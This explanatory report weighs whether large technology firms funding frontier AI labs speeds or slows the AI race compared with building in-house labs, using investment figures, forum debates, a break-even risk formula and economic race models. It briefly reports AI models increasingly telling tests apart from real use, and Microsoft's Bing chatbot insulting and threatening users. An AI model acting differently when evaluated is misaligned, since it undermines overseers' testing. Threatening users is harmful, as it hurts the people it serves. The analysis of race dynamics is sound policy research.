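# Does Big Tech Funding of Existing Frontier AI Labs Slow or Speed the AI Race, Compared with Building Rival Labs In-House?

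## The two choices and how to compare them

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the part of Google that makes Gemini. A large technology company that wants such models has two main ways to get them. It can fund a lab that it does not own outright, with money or computing power, or it can build an in-house lab, which it owns and runs itself, often with researchers from other labs. Either choice can increase competition among the labs, because funding can help a leading lab go faster and an in-house lab can add a competitor.

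Frontier labs need so much outside money mainly because of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. To train a model, a lab passes huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The lab then uses more compute to train the model in particular skills, and more again every time a customer gives the finished model a task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that more computing power in the initial training still improves capabilities, and that models also perform better when they compute for longer before answering.

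In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, and a deal with Google brought another 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the few companies that own machines on this scale, because they already run cloud businesses, which rent computing to other firms.

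These companies have several reasons to supply a lab. The lab is a customer. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the company's total. The cloud companies also resell the labs' models, and they profit if the lab's value rises. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put the two companies' combined paper gain on Anthropic at roughly $260 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November. A stake is also a form of insurance. The technology commentator Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls such holdings "clear hedges" on the companies' own AI work. OpenAI, in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), said it needed compute, distribution and capital when it announced $110 billion from Amazon,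 Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Many investors can supply capital, but Amazon can also supply compute and distribution.

### Speed and care

Race dynamics are the pressure on labs to go faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals might get ahead. Some of this pressure shows in how labs talk to investors. According to Axios, OpenAI boasted to shareholders in April 2026 that it had better access to compute than Anthropic, and said it expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030.

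The comparison is clearer if we separate speed from care. Speed is how soon a given capability exists in any lab. Care is what a lab does to find out whether a more capable model is dangerous, and to deal with what it finds, before it trains or releases that model. Care includes testing, protection against theft, and a willingness to wait when the results are bad. All of this takes staff, compute and time, and most of it is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. A lab with a rival close behind can therefore often cut back on care without breaking any rule. The temptation to do so may be growing, since the same team found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test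 from real use.

A single funding decision can speed up AI development while also making it more careful. Suppose a company gives $10 billion to a leading lab that tests its models thoroughly. The next generation of models probably arrives sooner, but the lab's lead over its rivals may also grow, which would give it more time for testing. Now suppose the company instead spends the $10 billion on an in-house lab that starts two years behind. This may not advance the frontier at all for a while, but the new lab has a strong reason to skip tests to catch up, and the leaders face one more competitor. Both outcomes are uncertain, and either could reverse if the funded lab were careless or the in-house lab cautious.

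How much each part matters depends on the source of the danger. Someone who expects an accident at a hurried lab will focus mostly on how careful the labs are, but those who think governments and researchers need more years to prepare will worry about losing time even if every lab behaves well.

### Who funds and who builds

Besides funding a lab or building one, a company can buy a whole lab, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014, after which the lab counts as in-house. It can also license models that someone else trains and use them in its own products. Many large companies do several of these at once.

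Microsoft is the fullest example of a company that both funds outside labs and builds its own models. It held about 27% of OpenAI in the spring of 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), and has a smaller investment in Anthropic. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, although Microsoft (2026) announced in April that the licence would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft also trains its own family of models, called MAI. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that in July the company was running some app features on MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission. Microsoft released seven more MAI models in November and advertised one of them as reaching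 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026).

Besides its large holding in Anthropic, Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Nvidia, whose processors many labs train on, committed $10 billion to a $26 billion sale of non-voting shares alongside Anthropic's public offering; Google committed the same amount, and Microsoft was among the other buyers, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

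The table below lists holdings and in-house efforts that seven large companies had by December 2026. The last column shows the date of each figure or announcement.

| Company | Funds or licenses | Builds | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI; $5 billion into Anthropic, plus shares at its public offering | MAI models | om.co, March 2026; Siegler, March 2026; Technopolis News and Microsoft AI, November 2026 |
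| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, without votes; roughly 5% of OpenAI | Nova models | Lichtenberg, November 2026; Insider Monkey, July 2026 |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic, without votes | Gemini models | Lichtenberg, November 2026 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion for OpenAI; $10 billion for Anthropic, then $10 billion more at its public offering | Chips, and the open Nemotron models | OpenAI, February 2026; Siegler, March 2026; Technopolis News, November 2026 |
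| Meta | 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data and not a frontier lab | Models from Meta Superintelligence Labs | Company announcements, June 2025 |
| SpaceX | No outside lab named in the announcement | Grok models, through xAI, which it took over | Company announcement, February 2026 |
| Apple | A licence to Google's Gemini | Its own models, with Gemini as the base for the next generation | Joint announcement with Google, January 2026 |

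All four companies with stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic also train their own models. Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that its large partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg). In practice, each company must decide how to divide its next few billion dollars between the outside lab and its own. We can't tell from a list of holdings whether the in-house effort would have been larger without the stake.

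### Other uses of the money

Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic by November 2026. Whether this sped up the race depends heavily on what would have happened had Amazon not invested. The investment seems to have sped up the race if Anthropic would simply have had $18 billion less, but it could have slowed the race if Amazon would have spent that money on its own lab instead.

There are at least four places where a funder's money could otherwise have gone.

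- An in-house lab. Here funding moves money from one frontier project to another, and the effect on the race depends on which of them would have used it faster and with less care.
- Another start-up. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a decision against one lab could easily become a larger cheque for the other. Total spending at the frontier might hardly change.
- The ordinary cloud business, such as data centres for banks, shops and hospitals. In this case money for a frontier lab adds to the race. The line is blurry, however, because a cloud company with spare machines may rent them to a frontier lab anyway, with or without a stake in it.
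- Shareholders. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to its owners through dividends and share purchases in a single quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That is nearly as much as the $11.8 billion that it had paid towards its whole funding commitment to OpenAI by the end of March, on om.co's figures.

The comparison between Microsoft's payments to shareholders and to OpenAI suggests that a dollar for an outside lab need not be a dollar less for the in-house one. A company this rich can fund both and send its shareholders a little less. Compute may be a tighter limit than cash, because a chip that is training Claude cannot train Nova at the same time, and new data centres take time to build. Lichtenberg recounts that Anthropic warned investors about the same conflict, since its cloud suppliers might put their own computing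 needs first. Funding an outside lab could therefore hold back the in-house one by tying up machines, even when it doesn't reduce the research budget.

If Amazon had not invested, Anthropic might have raised some of the same money elsewhere. Siegler notes that investment firms and sovereign wealth funds took part in its $30 billion round of early 2026, and its public offering in November was to raise $81.3 billion. If other investors would have replaced all of a funder's money, the funder's decision hardly changes how much the lab can spend, though it may still change where the lab gets its chips.

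The answer may differ from company to company. A funder with a strong lab of its own, like Google, faces a different decision from a company that would have to start from almost nothing. The answer also depends on whether the funded lab is ahead or behind, and whether it is more careful than the lab the funder would have built. The year matters a good deal too. Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through notes that convert into shares, and the cheaper notes convert at about $2.09 a share, Technopolis News reports. The price at the public offering was $83, so a dollar on the early terms bought about forty times as many shares. That dollar also went to a much smaller company, which probably had fewer other backers, while a dollar invested in late 2026 was added to a very large pool of money.

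### The available evidence

Most of the evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun these years with different investments. People who follow the labs closely have argued about where a funder's money would otherwise go. They identify mechanisms worth checking but seldom measure them. Formal models of races are stricter, since they derive labs' behavior from stated assumptions about prizes, risks and rivals. They can reveal mistakes in intuitive arguments, but their results are only as good as those assumptions. Economic research on part-ownership among competitors bears on whether a company with a stake in a rival competes less hard, but it is unclear how far findings about prices and output apply to a contest over new technology.

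Experiments with human players can come closest to isolating a cause, because the experimenter decides who starts behind and can hold the rest of the game fixed. But they cannot reproduce the real stakes or the way a large company makes decisions. Real contracts specify what a funder may do, such as appoint directors or use a lab's models, but the funder may not use those rights, and may also have influence that no contract mentions.

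The companies' own record shows whether and when funders went on to build in-house. But it covers only a handful of firms, all investing during the same boom, so a funder that expanded its in-house lab after buying a stake might have expanded it even more without one. Comparisons of safety practices have a similar weakness. If in-house labs publish more or less about testing than funded labs do, the difference might come from the founders, the lab's age or its distance from the frontier rather than from who funds it.

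## The argument that funding diverts money from less careful projects

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded two years earlier. Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) described Amazon as trying to catch up in generative AI and reported that Anthropic would move most of its software to Amazon's data centres and use Amazon's own chips. Amazon invested the last $2.75 billion the following March (Day and Metz, *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*, 2024).

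The deal set off an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI debate what the labs should do. Many of them had supported Anthropic because its founders said they would put safety first, and several now feared that Amazon would push it towards profit and speed. One commenter, however, wrote that large technology companies might not make race dynamics worse by working with existing frontier labs, because they could otherwise fund or poach people for a new competitor that cared less about risk. This would depend on how likely that competitor was to succeed, given that Amazon was not at the frontier.

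Another commenter compared Anthropic to a tax. The commenter argued that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put billions into an AI company with no interest in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, whereas Anthropic spends part of that money on alignment. The commenter guessed that the tax rate was about 50%, and thought it better for Amazon to pay than for charitable donors to, since donors could spend their money on other ways of reducing risk.

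Both versions hold only if Amazon's money would have gone into frontier AI anyway, whoever received it would have been less careful, and that lab would have been good enough at building models for its carelessness to do much harm.

### What the release of Claude 3 added

Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 and announced that the largest, Opus, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common tests. Readers soon noticed that Anthropic had compared Opus with a year-old version of GPT-4, and that a newer version scored higher than Opus on every test where both had results. The release still angered people who had understood that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the frontier. They also recalled a 2023 pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

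One participant in the debate defended such pitches by arguing that they diverted money from more dangerous organisations. An opponent doubted that OpenAI had found it any harder to raise capital, and objected that the supposed benefit came from misleading people. The defender then conceded that most of the money would not have gone to OpenAI, and said that venture capital would probably have gone to another start-up that didn't care about safety, while Google and other large companies would have spent their money on internal projects. The defender also conceded that a typical replacement start-up might advance AI less than Anthropic did, even if it was careless, and that better information on how Google divides its resources could change the conclusion.

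This argument is much narrower than the one about OpenAI. It is also more relevant to the choice between funding and building, because it concerns a large company's own budget.

bhauth (2024), in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, argued instead that close rivals make the whole field less attractive to investors. If OpenAI alone had the clearly best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices in a very large market. With several comparable products on sale, investors can't tell who will win, so they split their money. *Anthropic AI made the right call* adds that if the labs stay level, investors should also expect more competition later and therefore lower profits.

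This does not seem to have worried investors much. Close competition has clearly not left OpenAI or Anthropic short of money, and Amazon invested in both. A monopolist might have attracted even more than the two labs raised in 2026, but nobody can check that.

Some people in the 2024 debate also suggested that two strong labs could discourage everyone else from trying to compete. A newcomer might spend $10 billion to reach the top, and the leaders might then cut their prices or release a better model they had been holding back, leaving the newcomer in third place with few customers. If companies expected this, each dollar invested in a leading lab could prevent far more than a dollar of spending elsewhere. Others replied that Nvidia would rather sell chips to many labs than to two, and that governments would want models they didn't have to buy from someone else. The large funders also don't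 seem to have been entirely discouraged, since they all still train their own models.

### Whether there was another lab to fund

A commenter raised an early objection to the tax argument in 2023. Anthropic's founders included people who had done much of the work of scaling up OpenAI's GPT models. Without them, the commenter wrote, there would probably have been no other outside lab close to OpenAI for Amazon to invest in.

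Others answered that a rich company could hire people away from the top labs, and named the start-ups xAI and Inflection as alternatives. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors that included Microsoft and Nvidia, so big technology companies evidently could find other labs to fund that year. It is much less certain that Inflection would have become a serious competitor to OpenAI if it had also received Amazon's billions.

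The critics replied that perhaps xAI and Inflection got started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. If so, Anthropic helped create the rivals it was supposedly diverting money from. Another commenter thought ChatGPT was a more likely cause. The dates do not show which explanation is right. Both companies started after Anthropic. Inflection started in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but raised most of its money afterwards, and Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023.

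One participant pointed out that part of the disagreement came from comparing the deal with two different alternatives, one in which nobody ever founds Anthropic and one in which Anthropic exists but turns Amazon down. A company choosing whether to fund or build faces only the second. By September 2023, ChatGPT had been out for ten months, and Anthropic already existed whether or not Amazon invested. The claim that Anthropic intensified the race is therefore a stronger objection to founding the lab than to funding it. It still has some force against funding, because researchers who see Amazon pay billions for a minority stake have more reason to leave and start a lab themselves.

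A 2025 critique went back further and called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several other future founders published the "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves as its size, data and compute increase. According to the critique, this work showed competitors what to do. It also notes that Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's compute for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. From this it infers that OpenAI, with the founders' help, brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Anthropic then competed on capabilities too, for example with a 2023 model that could take in about 75,000 words at once and a 2024 model that could operate a web browser.

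If this is right, the founders helped create the appetite for frontier AI that the diversion argument takes for granted. But "a few years" is a guess, and the critique is by its own description one-sided. Google was also more active than this account suggests. In April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, it announced a language model with about three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

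Some people at OpenAI had defended early scaling by warning of a hardware overhang. If labs held back while chips kept improving, they argued, someone would later use all that hardware at once, and society would have less time to adjust. The critics replied that labs' use of more chips also leads manufacturers to make more. This is directly relevant to funding by cloud companies, which often build new data centres for the labs they invest in.

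### Pressure from the funder

Many of the early objections to the deal concerned Amazon's influence. Commenters noted that Amazon would own part of Anthropic and also supply its computing, so it could create problems for the lab in several ways. One pointed to Microsoft, which already had a minority stake in OpenAI when it released a chatbot in Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4 and sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

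Defenders of the deal replied that Amazon would hold only a minority stake and, as far as they knew, no board seat. Anthropic had said that its governance would not change. Another commenter thought that founders of private companies rarely lose control to outside investors by accident, and asked for evidence that it happens often.

The Bing example shows that a funder can be careless with a lab's technology, but not that Microsoft made OpenAI hurry, because Microsoft released the chatbot itself, using a model it had obtained from OpenAI. Microsoft would have had at least as much control over an in-house lab, where the same managers could decide both how to train the model and when to release it. Pressure from a funder is therefore a reason to build a lab in-house only if it makes the outside lab less careful than the funder's own lab would have been.

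Later funding came with a more direct incentive. Amazon's investment in Anthropic reached $13 billion in April 2026, and the two companies agreed that Amazon might add another $20 billion if their partnership met certain commercial milestones, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026). The prospect of that money gives Anthropic a reason to release products on schedule, even if Amazon never asks it to.

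### Whether the funded lab is safer

Competitors can also put pressure on a lab. In a March 2024 comment on *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, Joseph Miller questioned whether a lab with safety-conscious leaders would be any safer. He argued that if alignment is very hard, Anthropic's systems are as likely to kill everyone as another lab's, and trying a bit harder will not help. He added that such leaders must almost always make the same decisions as everybody else to stay in front.

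Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, was more hopeful. He expected Anthropic to put extra resources into testing and alignment, and did not think more money would make it skimp on either. But he acknowledged that this would reassure only people who trusted Anthropic's methods. If those methods don't work, other labs may copy them and everyone may feel safer than they are.

Miller and Riggs disagree mostly about how hard the technical problem is. If ordinary mistakes cause most of the danger, more testing should catch some of them, and it is better to fund a careful lab than a careless one. If nobody knows how to control very capable models, the careful lab may be hardly any safer. How much more careful the funded labs have been is a separate question, and the answer may differ between companies.

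### Talent and money

The diversion argument also assumes that Amazon could have used its money to build a strong lab. In 2023, Amazon may have lacked skilled researchers more than money. If few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and most of them already work at the leading labs, Amazon's own team might have spent another $4 billion on chips it could not yet use well.

Some commenters thought a rich company could simply hire the people it needed. Anthropic's history gives this some support, since a small group left OpenAI, founded the company in 2021 and had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022. But that group left together after a bitter dispute with OpenAI's leaders, and it is unclear whether Amazon could have assembled a similar group with money alone.

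If talent was what limited Amazon's own lab, the case for diversion is weaker, because more money would have done little there. This objection applies less to Google, which already employed DeepMind's researchers and could have used more money immediately. Another commenter thought that Amazon and Apple were bound to join the race anyway, by buying a company or by hiring and reorganising. If so, Amazon's stake in Anthropic might have diverted almost nothing.

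### The break-even point

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how these disagreements fit together. It is this report's own, not taken from the forum debates.

Let *a* be the risk that one more dollar adds at the funded lab, and *b* the risk that one more dollar adds at the funder's in-house lab. Let *d* be the displacement, the share of each dollar given to the outside lab that the funder would otherwise have spent on its own rival models. A dollar of funding then adds *a* at the outside lab. It also takes *d* dollars away from the in-house lab, which removes a risk of *d* × *b*. The overall change is

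*a* − *d* × *b*

and this is negative, meaning that funding lowers risk, only if

*d* > *a* / *b*.

The rest of the dollar comes from uses such as dividends or ordinary data centres, which add no risk in this calculation.

Suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, so that a dollar adds twice as much risk in-house as at Anthropic. The break-even displacement is then one half. If Amazon took three quarters of its $4 billion investment from the budget for its own models, the investment would add 4 units of risk at Anthropic and remove 6 at Amazon, so risk would fall by 2. If it took only a quarter from that budget, the investment would remove only 2 units at Amazon, and risk would rise by 2. If *a* and *b* are equal, as Miller's argument implies, Amazon would have to take every dollar from its own lab to leave risk unchanged, so funding could never lower it.

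The table works out the change in risk from a $4 billion investment in four cases.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Break-even *d* | Change if *d* = 1/4 | Change if *d* = 3/4 | Change if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded lab half as risky per dollar | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Funded lab three quarters as risky | 1.5 | 2 | 3/4 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| Both equally risky | 2 | 2 | 1 | +6 | +2 | 0 |
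| Funded lab twice as risky | 2 | 1 | None up to 1 | +7 | +5 | +4 |

The last case could arise even if the in-house lab is more careless. Risk per dollar depends on both how much a lab achieves with its money and how carefully it works, so a careless lab that is far behind may add little danger for some years. The defender of Anthropic's pitches made the same concession about start-ups in 2024. The last case may well describe Amazon in 2023.

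The 50% tax corresponds to the first row if both labs' ordinary spending is equally dangerous and money for alignment neither adds nor removes risk. A lab that spends half its money on alignment is then half as risky per dollar. In general, the break-even displacement is one minus the tax rate, so with a 10% tax, Amazon would have to take more than 90% of the money from its own models for the funding to reduce risk. Supporters could fairly object that good alignment research lowers risk, including at other labs that adopt it, which would reduce *a* further. But the 50% was only a guess, and with computing bills as large as Anthropic's, the share that goes to alignment is probably smaller.

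In a 2025 discussion, another commenter suggested figures for harm per dollar of 100 for an average frontier AI company and 75 for Anthropic. Those figures give the second row, where funding breaks even at three-quarters displacement. The commenter also saw a substantial chance, though below one half, that Anthropic was the most harmful of the companies, because its attention to safety might reassure people and so prevent good regulation. If that were true, *a* would be larger than *b*, and even complete displacement would not offset the harm.

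Two cases raised in the debates change the formula. First, if part of the money would have gone to another start-up, that share times the start-up's risk per dollar should be added to *d* × *b*. Second, the funded lab may not end up with a full extra dollar for each dollar invested. An early investor in Anthropic later wrote that the lab could have raised an equivalent sum from others just as easily. If other investors would have replaced a share *r* of the funder's money, the break-even falls to *a* × (1 − *r*) / *b*. With *a* at 1, *b* at 2 and half the money replaceable, displacement of more than a quarter is enough. The break-even falls only if the displaced investors don't put their money into another frontier lab.

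The formula leaves out hiring. A company that builds its own lab usually hires researchers away from other labs, which may slow those labs down or spread their methods. The amount of money spent doesn't measure either effect.

The argument also leaves out how rivals react. Miller thought a perceived lead did more than actual capability to make competitors race faster, so a large investment in Anthropic might lead OpenAI to spend more. Riggs thought Claude 3 was unlikely to bring OpenAI's next release forward. A new in-house lab could also provoke rivals, perhaps more strongly, because it adds a competitor even if it spends little at first.

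Finally, *a* may change after the funder has paid. A lab that was half as risky per dollar when Amazon first invested could become less careful as it came to depend on Amazon's chips and further payments. Each test it dropped would raise the break-even displacement.

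## What race models say about one more lab and about more money

The break-even formula assumes that other labs don't react, but a lab might cut its testing when a new rival appears, or slow down when an existing rival slows down. Many formal models of such reactions build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper published in a journal in 2016. It describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, precautions slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions determine whether a disaster follows. Each team therefore has a reason to be slightly less careful than its rivals. The race settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choices.

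In these models, building a lab adds a competitor, while funding an existing lab gives a current competitor more resources. Whether building also adds compute depends on where the new lab's chips come from. If Amazon builds new data centres for its own lab, the race gains both a competitor and more compute. If Amazon instead gives its lab chips that it would have rented to Anthropic, more labs share the same compute. Economists have modelled both cases.

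### How a racing lab chooses its speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on the effect of an extra competitor. It models a takeoff period, which starts when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. All labs have the same amount of compute. Each uses 5% of it for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest. If labs use 50% of their compute to make models more capable, the takeoff lasts 18 months. If they use 25%, it lasts about 22 months, which leaves more time for safety research to make the later, more dangerous models safer.

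Each lab tries to maximise

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*).

Here *H* is the total hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe from all the labs added up over the whole takeoff, and e^(−*H*) is the chance that everyone survives. A total hazard of 1.39, for example, leaves a 25% chance. *T* is the month in which the lab finishes. Labs would rather have their money sooner, so future gains are discounted at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month. Π is a prize for commercial leadership, which the lab wins with probability *p*, and *B* is what each surviving lab keeps whether it wins or not. Gan makes the prize three times as large as *B*, so with three labs it is half of the industry's total potential gain, a share Gan calls π.

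Finishing early helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month adds about 8% to the odds and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of both its rivals would win 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

Suppose three evenly matched labs are all on course to finish in 18 months, and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. It gains 0.25% from the shorter wait. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 33% to about 35%, which adds another 2.5% to its expected payoff. But finishing earlier increases the risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy the payoffs of all three labs. If they all finished a month earlier, the total risk would rise by *V*, which Gan calls the value of a month. One lab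 that speeds up alone adds only a third of *V*. It will therefore hold back only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.3%.

This threshold is the racing hurdle, the cut in catastrophe hazard that a lab demands before it accepts one more month of delay. For *N* labs it equals

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The first term is the labs' impatience, multiplied by *N* because each lab speeding up alone adds only one *N*th of the hazard that all of them would add by speeding up together. The second term is the incentive to win the prize. With three labs, impatience accounts for 0.75 percentage points of the hurdle and the prize for 7.5.

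If the labs chose one speed together, their hurdle would be only 0.25%, because one of them would get the prize at any speed. Gan finds that they would cut research to 0.06% of their compute and take 69 months. The probability of catastrophe would then be 6%, compared with 75% in the race.

### From two labs to four

Adding a lab raises the hurdle, partly because each lab then causes a smaller fraction of the total danger and partly because there is one more rival to take the prize from. As more labs collect *B*, the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, which lowers the hurdle, but not by enough to cancel these effects. The table gives Gan's results for two, three and four labs.

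| Racing labs | Hurdle from impatience, *Nr* | Hurdle from the prize | Total hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A third lab raises the modeled probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and a fourth raises it by 6. The fourth adds less because safety takes 5% of each lab's compute, and labs soon reach the 95% limit on what they can use for research.

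Most of the figures in the row for three labs are scenario inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assumes the 50% research share, and picks the κ that makes three racing labs choose that share. The other rows show what would happen with fewer or more labs if a three-lab race matched these inputs. If the three-lab race had a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If the chance were below about 12%, no value of κ would fit, because impatience alone would push the labs past a 50% research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

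Each added lab also brings as much compute of its own as each other lab has. This fits a large company that builds new data centres for its in-house lab better than one that takes chips away from an outside lab.

Gan also assumes that a fixed amount of hazard is divided among the labs, so that each of four labs carries a quarter of it. This isolates the change in incentives, but a fourth lab that trains its own dangerous model doesn't make the other three models any safer. Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab carries the same hazard however many labs there are. A lab that speeds up then causes the same extra danger whether it has one rival or four, and only the incentive to win the prize changes. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle in this version works out at about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so a fourth lab would slow the others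 very slightly. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total danger still rises with each added lab, because a catastrophe can start in one more place.

So an extra lab could add risk without making the others hurry, but only if it is dangerous itself, and an in-house lab that starts far behind may not be for some time. Gan doesn't model a late starter, but the contest formula gives an idea of how much the leaders would worry about one. A lab two years behind three level rivals would win the prize about 5% of the time, and each leader's chance would fall from 33% to 32%. With a fixed hazard per lab, the leaders' hurdle would barely change. They would have a reason to speed up only if they expected the newcomer to catch up.

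Armstrong and colleagues found that the effect of an extra team depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. If every team knows how capable all the teams are, or if none knows even its own capability, an extra team never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can make the race safer. For teams that consider a rival's success half as bad as a disaster, the formulas give a 56% risk of disaster with two teams and 72% with five if the gap between the strongest and weakest possible team is no larger than the advantage a team gets from dropping all precautions. If the gap is five times that large, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on precautions when the gap is that large, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against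 one.

Frontier labs are probably closer to the case where every lab knows the others' capabilities, because they release models that anyone can test. But they keep their newest models private for a while, so the private case still has some relevance.

Polborn (2025) analysed a different kind of race and reached a conclusion even more favourable to new entrants. The players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown limit. Most of the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further players make the competition less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If AI development works like this, the effect of a company building its own lab could depend mostly on how reckless the new lab is. It might make the race more reckless if it were bolder than all the existing labs, but perhaps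 not otherwise.

Polborn's and Gan's results conflict, and no observation so far shows which model is closer to the truth. Gan's model has the advantage of treating speed, safety research and danger at each level of capability separately. But its numerical results depend on many assumed values, and each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and can't react to events along the way.

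### More compute for an existing lab

Funding an existing lab does not add a rival, and this matters in Gan's model. Gan doesn't consider a lab with more compute than the others, but the result follows from the equations. Suppose a cloud company doubles the compute of one of the three racing labs, which had been using half of its compute for research. The lab can now keep its old pace by using 25%, and it has no reason to go faster, because that pace was already its best response to the other two labs. It would use the extra compute for customers, and the race would continue as before. If it instead kept using half of its compute for research, it would finish in a little over 14 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would rise by two or three percentage points.

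A fourth lab with the same amount of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. On these assumptions, funding an existing lab is safer than building a rival one.

The result depends heavily on what limits the labs' speed. In Gan's three-lab race, the labs could do more research with the chips they have, and hold back only because a catastrophe could kill them or destroy their business. Real labs say they are short of compute. If OpenAI or Anthropic wants to do more research but can't get the chips, an investment that brings chips will make it faster. The same would happen in Gan's four-lab race, where every lab already does as much research as it can.

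Scarcity is central to the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the economists call doom. The model includes no customers for firms to spend leftover resources on.

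When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. This is the closest match to a cloud company that starts its own lab with chips it would otherwise have rented to an outside one. In the break-even formula, displacement is complete, since every chip in the new lab comes out of the old one. But the formula treats each lab's risk per dollar as fixed, whereas in this model the split makes both labs riskier per dollar because each prioritizes speed more. Comparing the two labs as they were before the split would therefore understate the harm from building a new one.

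More resources for each firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources can make the outcome safer. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, explains that developers can then spend more on safety alongside capabilities. Above that number, extra resources raise the risk, and firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate" and hope to win.

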